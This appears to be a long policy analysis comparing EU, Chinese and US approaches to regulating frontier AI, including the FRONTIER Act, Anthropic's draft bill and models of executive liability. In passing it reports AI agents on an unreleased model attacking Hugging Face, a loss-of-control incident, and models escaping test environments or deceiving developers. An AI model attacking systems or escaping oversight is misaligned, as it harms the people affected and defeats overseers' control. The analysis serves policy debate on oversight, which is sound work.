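Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies because many of the costs are fixed. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance, which together is less than 10% of the price. But a company also needs a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for making products consistently. The study behind the assessment estimated that creating one from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. For a start-up with a single product, setting up the system could cost more than the product sells for.

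Defenders reply that a company can spread the cost over many sales, and that makers of medical devices already have such a system. Since July, the EU has also let independent small and medium-sized firms follow a simpler version of some quality rules and use a simplified form for technical documents. Their maximum fine is the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that broke the high-risk rules would therefore face a fine of at most €60,000.

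The Act has no such concession in its article on fines for general-purpose models. If the same start-up made such a model, the cap would be €15 million, more than seven times its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose a fine near that size, but the maximum may still worry a nervous investor.

The biggest change so far is a delay caused by slow standards. Official technical standards are supposed to turn broad duties, such as "accuracy", into something an engineer can test. They were not ready in time, and neither were many of the national authorities that would approve notified bodies. This was the reason for the delay, according to the July amendments, and keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. Work on the standards continues, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* by Danish Standards, which helps write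 them.

The delay is reasonable, because a company can't prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But it also gives companies that dislike the rules an incentive to slow the standards down, since companies help write them and now know that late standards can postpone the law by 16 months. A system already on sale before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, so a vendor of hiring software has a reason to launch in November 2027 and change little afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

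The regulator is small for its task. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By comparison, METR has six people working on Anthropic alone. The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and hire outside evaluators, but it would compete with the companies for the same few people. The July regulation requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

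A small office could still be effective if it concentrated on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years and that regulators should focus on the developers of the most capable models. The requests in August fit that advice, but a Commission official described the office's approach as a "constructive dialogue". US pressure may encourage caution. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules, President Trump threatened the EU with severe consequences. As at the US Federal Trade Commission, enforcement depends on whether the Commission's leaders choose to use their powers.

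### China's check before release

China requires a check before the public gets access, which the EU does not require for general-purpose models. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must first complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The company tests the service itself or hires a testing firm, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials can test the service themselves before the national regulator adds it to a public list.

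China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in early 2024, with pass marks. A national standard with similar requirements has since replaced the document. Among other things:

- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, which cover 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.
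- It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, which stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.
- The company must check its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright, and false information, but the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The assessment is therefore partly a censorship tool. A democracy could not copy its criteria, though the procedure would be easier to adopt.

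By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them during that year, and the total had passed 600 by November 2025. The early checks delayed products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, after the first approvals. The numbers since then suggest that a compulsory check before release can handle many services a year without stopping an industry. The public list contains only accepted services, so it doesn't show how many companies gave up or how many applications the regulator refused.

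The comparison has limits for frontier safety, because checking whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers is much easier than finding out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would deceive its developers. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for such risks, since a model that helped with one dangerous request in ten would not be safe. An EU version would need thorough tests by capable evaluators and would take much longer for each model, but it would need to cover only a few dozen models a year, far fewer than the hundreds of services that China checks.

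### Models that never reach the market

Both systems depend on a product reaching the public. China's rules exempt services that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. The duty to evaluate and report on general-purpose models therefore probably did not cover that model, and it was not on the market to be withdrawn. The developer of a released model must also assess systemic risks that come from its "development". The AI Office could argue that this duty extends to a separate model that the company keeps to itself, but it is uncertain whether it does. For such models, an assessor who works inside the company may find out more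 than a regulator who controls only what the company may sell.

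## US federal proposals: licensed evaluators and the power to block a model

Unlike the EU, American states have dealt with unreleased models by regulating the company instead of the product. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers assess the risks of models that only their own staff use. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets anyone block a model, and Congress is now debating who should have that power.

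### What the state laws compel

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (AiNews, *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*). These companies must publish a safety framework, disclose their risk analyses, report safety incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state in confidence, and respect whistleblower protections (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

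The RAISE Act requires much the same but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its maximum fine rises to $3 million after the first violation. In 2025 Anthropic took in about $1 million every two hours, so the fines alone are unlikely to change such a company's behavior.

Both laws leave the content of the safety framework largely to the developer, which sets its own risk thresholds and chooses how to test for them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, which also appears in Illinois's law and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to Anthropic, the advantage is that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments when models get more capable or competition gets tougher.

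Anthropic keeps both a compliance framework written for SB 53 and similar laws and a voluntary policy that describes what the company thinks best practice should be. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, but that threshold is in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 is little help in enforcing it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Any company's lawyers would advise the same, because a company can be fined only for breaking a promise in the legal document.

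### The main bill before Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. OpenAI has endorsed the bill's requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

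The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers more duties as they get bigger, measured by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
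| Very large frontier | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

The yearly auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, and needs relevant expertise but no licence. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the White House accord, nobody outside the company does that. A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

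The IVO's benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through a weapon, a crime the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. In an invented example, a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would not accept that risk, especially those who would be near the disaster and get little of the benefit.

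An IVO would have much stronger rights than METR or Apollo Research have now. The company would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The public would get a redacted version, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that look too broad.

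The company still chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, as factories in Gujarat once did with their auditors. The bill has two safeguards that Gujarat's old system lacked. An IVO must be independent of the AI industry, not just of its client, and the Under Secretary can order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial.

The bill is weaker on what follows a bad report. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and within a week the IVO gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. A developer that refuses access or skips a report faces fines of up to $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't expressly require repairs, so unless the Under Secretary's rules do, a company could publish its IVO's finding that its safeguards are inadequate and carry on as before.

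### How Commerce could stop a model

If the danger is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model, even one the company uses only internally. The process works like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
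2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

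Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and individuals who do so wilfully could go to prison.

The bill defines "imminent" broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending," and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of the harms above. Read literally, this would cover a model that could already help someone make a pathogen, even if no one had tried to use it that way. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

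The Hugging Face attack probably would not have triggered an order, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. But OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours, and Commerce could have required an immediate assessment. Under the voluntary arrangement, OpenAI and the investigators negotiated which questions to ask.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It uses almost the same thresholds for harm as the FRONTIER Act but makes a model much harder to stop. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. No other federal agency could suspend a model on its own either.

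The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the independent evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft, the judge must also weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't mention the harm from not blocking a model.

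Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would register with Commerce but need no licence, and Commerce could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Scholl made the same prediction about California's verifiers.

Hashim and Bullock both like parts of the draft, which has better rules on security and auditors' access than the FRONTIER Act and deals with models that escape their test environments. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the company's June proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law.

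On 30 November, Dario Amodei published an outline that is much stricter than the draft. It has five parts:

- Developers assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or third parties they license test the models, and the government can block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with the access of employees.
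- A new frontier model may not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Developers may not go beyond set levels of capability until their safeguards reach matching standards.

The table compares the three proposals that would leave frontier AI legal.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Three tiers of frontier developer | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
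| Do evaluators need a licence? | IVOs do; yearly auditors don't | No, they register and certify themselves | Yes, unless a government agency does the testing |
| Whom do they tell? | Commerce and the company together; the public gets a redacted report | Commerce, within 72 hours if a risk is imminent | Regulators could see sensitive material that the public doesn't |
| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The government, through an administrative process |
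| On what proof? | An imminent catastrophic risk, with adequate evidence | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe, which the judge assesses afresh | An unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind capabilities |
| Does it override state law? | Yes, on transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Yes, on the same subjects, and it limits states' power to suspend models | Mostly not; states could be stricter |

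The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law among the state laws the FRONTIER Act targets. Federal audits would therefore replace Illinois's compulsory yearly audits. California's new rules for auditors might survive, because the bill bars states from putting duties on developers, not auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, was the best federal framework yet but would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The FRONTIER Act would override state law on fewer subjects, but it would still stop California from adding compulsory frontier audits.

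### Permission beforehand or an order afterwards

None of these proposals makes developers wait for approval of every new model, but a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest. It would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, welcomes the bill as a foundation for government oversight in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). In September, OpenAI asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*), which could mean something similar.

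These systems differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. Suppose evaluators have four days with a model and can't tell whether it would help an amateur make a pathogen. The model stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe to get permission, but it goes on sale if the government must show that it is dangerous to get a court order.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new models, two are dangerous. Tests clearly show that one of them is dangerous, but are inconclusive about the other and about 20 of the 98 safe models.

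| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must prove safety | 0 | 20 |
| Government must prove danger | 1 | 0 |

If a disaster costs $100 billion and each delay costs $1 billion, requiring proof of safety is the better rule, since it avoids a $100 billion loss for $20 billion in delays. It is the worse rule if a disaster costs only $10 billion. Better tests would make the choice of rule matter less because they would leave the safety of fewer models unclear. Tests for deception and loss of control are currently poor, so who bears the burden of proof could decide many cases.

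The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government but makes it fairly light. The Secretary can act on a preliminary determination and justify it later, to officials in the same department, and a court then asks mainly whether the decision was reasonable. Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before anything happens. Amodei's outline divides the burden: the government would have to show an unacceptable risk in order to block a model, but a developer whose model had passed a capability threshold would have to show that its safeguards had kept up. (EU regulators also carry the burden for general-purpose models, since companies can release them without approval.)

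In June the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and customers lost access from 12 June to 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A president who disliked a company could misuse an emergency power in the same way, which is a serious argument for involving a judge. Bullock, who otherwise prefers the FRONTIER Act, accepts this risk as a reason to limit the power, as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

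The FRONTIER Act offers some protection. The Secretary would have to give reasons and tell Congress within three days, and no federal official could use another law to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That last rule might have blocked the June action, though the government could have given a different reason. Even so, a provisional order could keep a model offline for 45 days before a court could consider anything except a constitutional claim. That is more than twice as long as Anthropic's models were unavailable in June. Letting Commerce suspend a model at once but requiring it to persuade a judge within about two weeks would address both fears better than either text does.

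Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead propose a ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar wrote in reply to Amodei's essay, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Nobody would have to prove that a particular model will hurt anyone, and a licensed evaluator's approval could not make a banned system legal. Somebody would still have to decide whether a system has the forbidden traits, and a company would contest that decision as fiercely as a finding of danger. The magazine Reason argues that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI.

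### Capture and commercial motives

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would end up serving the firms they regulate. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that only established companies can afford large legal teams, so they will write the rules and then shut out new competitors.

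This objection to the FRONTIER Act is weak when it rests on compliance costs. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to publish a report on each frontier model and disclose critical incidents, but would not need an auditor. In a statement published by Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, says it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small firms, but as training gets more efficient, a cheaply trained model could become as dangerous as today's largest ones and still fall below the thresholds.

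The objection is stronger for standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants for an IVO licence propose their own tests, and very few organisations know enough about frontier models to apply. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that money and personal history tie much of the AI safety field to Anthropic, so its friends would end up judging its rivals. The column is hostile and exaggerates by treating every connection as control. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies. But personal ties matter too, and Commerce would have to examine them before deciding that an applicant is independent of the industry. If it applied that test very strictly, there might be no eligible applicants.

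The companies plainly have commercial reasons for what they propose. Anthropic went public shortly before Amodei's essay, and its share price rose about 9% on the day the essay appeared, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Investors did not seem to expect the plan to hurt the company, although one day's price movement is poor evidence.

The text of each proposal is a better guide than its author's motives. The October draft would have protected Anthropic by making its models hard to block and letting it choose unlicensed evaluators. It also fell short of the standard Anthropic set in June, when it said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The November outline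 would restrict Anthropic more than the FRONTIER Act would. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the new rules, whereas a company that only wanted protection would have asked for compliance to shield it from liability.

### When an official pass misleads

A licensed evaluator's approval could create more false confidence than a voluntary audit, because customers would see the government behind it. Fatima Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the audits OpenAI proposed in June rely on methods that don't yet exist. (Khan works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and is a different person from the former FTC chair.)

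Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may license an IVO only after finding that every element of its plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. An honest official might conclude that nobody can yet promise this. But very large developers don't need an IVO until a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for clients, so the duty never starts if Commerce issues no licence. If Commerce issues licences too easily, companies can display approvals that mean little.

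The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, defends licensing because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. To keep approvals current, the bill requires an IVO to describe the limits of its assessment and to withdraw a favourable finding within seven days if new information undermines it. An IVO can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete. It can also lose it if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, so it has a reason to report problems.

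The bill, however, makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits by injured people unless wilful misconduct leads to death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might refuse the work, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe would bankrupt it. But with immunity this broad, the only penalty an IVO faces for careless work is losing its licence.

### Open-weight models and the cost of waiting

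Trump has argued that strict rules on American companies would help China close the gap in AI, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. Amodei concedes that US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates that models whose weights anyone can download are only about three months behind the closed models that the public can use. The best of these open-weight models is Chinese.

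On the face of it, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two-thirds or all of that lead. That overstates the cost. Amodei's wait would keep a new model from helping to build its successor, but the company could still sell it and could go on doing research with the previous one. Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. (The numbers are invented.) Working for 90 days at the lower speed costs the company 9 days of progress:

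$$90 \times \frac{2.0 - 1.8}{2.0} = 9$$

If the new model jumped from, say, 1.5 times to 3 times, the same wait would cause a 45-day setback. So the setback is small when models improve gradually and large when one improves suddenly, which is when people most need time to study it.

A delay by one company may have little effect. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a model of AI progress, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its rivals have not stopped.

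Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, a company that slows down alone gives up much of its lead, while the public gains a few days. This is a strong argument for binding all the leading companies at once. Amodei makes a similar argument about the White House accord, saying that one company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public.

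A federal law would still not bind everyone. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", so on paper it covers a Chinese developer with American users, but a fine could be hard to collect in China. A suspension order also could not recall weights that people have already downloaded. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not unrelated people who have a copy.

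Amodei's answer is to slow China's developers by other means, such as blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs. These measures might extend the lead, but they would not preserve it indefinitely.

That makes permanently blocking a dangerous model less useful, because a comparable one may soon be free to download. A temporary block can still be worthwhile. If a model is very good at finding security holes, holding it back for 90 days gives software companies time to fix their products before criminals have something similar. This works less well for biology, where defences can take years to build.

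Compulsory evaluation would also take time to set up. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of December. If Commerce then licensed the first IVO in April 2028, OpenAI would not need to retain one until April 2029. The bill has no waiting period for the power to suspend a model, so Commerce would hold that power nine months before any licensed evaluator existed and 21 months before OpenAI had to retain one.

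### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and any new one will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks Democrats could pass AI legislation but the White House may not welcome it.

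The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since the day it was introduced and will almost certainly have to start again. It is still the best placed of the proposals because it has sponsors from both parties and a complete text. Its override of state laws will be the hardest part to agree on. Democrats have largely resisted such provisions, but many Republicans and technology companies want a federal law mainly for this purpose. A stricter bill with a narrower override would pass the House more easily, but Trump might be less willing to sign it.

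In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on their own bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the senators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. With about four weeks left, thezvi worries that Congress will override state laws in exchange for weak federal rules.

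Anthropic's October draft is unlikely to be adopted as written, since the company has promised to revise it and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for much more. No bill yet contains Amodei's outline. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. But parts of the outline could be included in other bills, and Bullock expects several bills on embedded auditors in the coming months.

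The Sanders and Casar ban is the least likely to become law under this president. But in November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei wants to slow the same activity with a waiting period, so a compromise on it is easier to imagine than one on superintelligence as a whole.

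## Personal liability for executives: Sarbanes-Oxley, British banking and AI

Almost every penalty in the federal proposals would fall on a company. The main exception in the FRONTIER Act is prison for people who wilfully defy an order suspending a model. Rules in other industries go further. American chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts, British banks must name the manager responsible for each part of the business, and executives can be convicted under American food and drug law even if they never knew about the offence.

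### Who pays a company's fine

Shareholders pay a company's fine, though most of them had no part in the decision that led to it. The manager who made the decision loses money only through shares or a smaller bonus, and may have left by the time a court rules. For example, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 partly over the launch of a model in 2024, so anyone who helped rush that launch has had two years to leave the company.

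A company also can't pay more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so even a company that weighs every risk to its own money will ignore the rest. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures, is based on a similar concern that frontier AI could do more harm than any victim or business customer could absorb or insure. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), the nonprofit behind the bill, adds that victims could sue as a group, and that a developer who releases a model's weights would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. These rules would help victims win, but they wouldn't increase the amount a company is able to pay.

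An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April would instead limit lawsuits over mass harm against developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

An example shows how little of a company fine reaches the person in charge. Suppose a chief executive must choose between releasing a model now and testing it for three more months. The numbers are invented except the fine, which equals 100 days at the ordinary daily maximum in a House bill on AI shutdowns, as described in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*.

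- Extra profit from releasing now: $1 billion
- Chief executive's share of the company: 2%
- Chance that the model does harm and the authorities prove that the company skipped the tests: 10%
- Fine on the company: $200 million
- Personal penalty: a $20 million fine and a ten-year ban from the industry, which costs the executive $15 million a year in pay, so $170 million in all

| | Gain from early release | Loss if punished | Expected loss | Net gain |
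|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, with the company fine | $1 billion | $200 million | $20 million | $980 million |
| Chief executive, with the company fine | $20 million | $4 million | $0.4 million | $19.6 million |
| Chief executive, with the personal penalty | $20 million | $170 million | $17 million | $3 million |

To take $170 million from the chief executive through a 2% shareholding, a court would have to fine the company $8.5 billion, nearly twice Anthropic's revenue for 2025:

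$$\frac{\$170\text{ million}}{0.02} = \$8.5\text{ billion}$$

But with a 10% chance of punishment, the personal penalty still isn't quite enough to stop the early release. A 12% chance would be enough. At 1%, the executive would expect to lose only $1.7 million, which would hardly affect the decision.

The example leaves out prison, conscience, and the lawsuits and lost customers that can cost far more than a regulator's fine. Still, it suggests looking at how much a manager stands to lose under the existing laws and how often anyone is punished.

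### Sarbanes-Oxley: signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after Enron's collapse, partly to stop chief executives from denying responsibility for their companies' accounts. The act also created the auditors' oversight board. Section 302 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. In it, they state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important falsehood, and they accept responsibility for the company's internal controls. They also confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers.

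Section 906 requires another certificate, this time backed by criminal law. An executive who signs it knowing that the report is wrong faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the executive signs wilfully, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

Prosecutors must prove that an executive knew a certificate was false, which is hard to do. The first chief executive to stand trial over these certificates was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five people who had served as its finance chief pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and several testified against Scrushy. The defence argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

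Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley against chief executives. Thousands of listed companies file four reports a year, so executives sign tens of thousands of certificates, and the chance that any one of them leads to prison is tiny. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bring civil cases, more often adds a charge of false certification to other fraud charges.

The act also has a milder penalty that doesn't depend on the executive's own fault. Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the commission can make the chief executive and finance chief return a year's bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the commission had not accused Jenkins of taking part in the company's fraud.

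The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounts more and more until Sarbanes-Oxley passed in 2002, and much less afterwards. But companies then increasingly met their profit targets by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such changes are harder for an auditor to object to than manipulated accounts, and may do shareholders more damage.

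It is also hard to separate the certificates' effect from that of the auditors' new supervisor and the shock of Enron, which arrived at the same time. Studies of share prices, which could show whether investors believed the certificates, disagree. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no reaction when large companies first certified their accounts in the summer of 2002, while Beverly Hirtle found that banks' shares rose.

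Pichai, Zuckerberg and Huang already certify their companies' reports under Sarbanes-Oxley, and Anthropic's executives will have to do so now that the company is listed. The certification required by section 302 covers the whole report, so a knowingly false passage about safety could in principle make it false if the passage mattered to investors. But the law protects investors, and the people at risk from a dangerous model may not own shares in the company that made it.

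### The Senior Managers Regime: naming the person in advance

Under Britain's law on bankers, a manager's liability doesn't depend on what they knew. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019, is meant to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A bank must get the regulators' approval for each senior manager and give the regulators a written statement of what that person is responsible for.

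If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can punish the manager for failing to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament's original version required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but shortly before the regime began, Parliament shifted the burden of proof to the regulators.

Regulators have punished few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. A case more relevant to AI involved the bank TSB, which moved its customers' records to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure the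 bank supervised the supplier handling the move.

The case shows that an authority can judge a manager's preparations for a risky launch without proving that the manager intended harm. But the penalty was mild. Abarca's fine was under 0.2% of the bank's and came five years after the event.

British law also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors do not appear to have used this offence, partly because no large British bank has since collapsed in that way.

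Evidence on how the regime has affected conduct is mostly opinion. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, reviewed it in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individuals' behaviour. Firms have a reason to give their supervisor that answer, and the survey had no comparison group. It does suggest that firms saw some value in the regime, but they also found it laborious, and in 2025 the government proposed halving the burden.

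### The responsible officer rule: conviction without intent

The American rule on responsible corporate officers requires the least proof. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a drug wholesaler that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about them. The Court reasoned that Congress could put the risk on people who could find out about a danger, because the public could not protect itself.

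The leading case, decided in 1975, concerned John Park, president of Acme Markets, a national food chain with about 36,000 employees. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found rodents in the company's warehouses, and Park had delegated the cleaning to staff. The Supreme Court held that a manager whose position carried the authority to prevent or correct a violation is guilty if they failed to do so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that prevention was impossible. Park could not show this and was fined $250.

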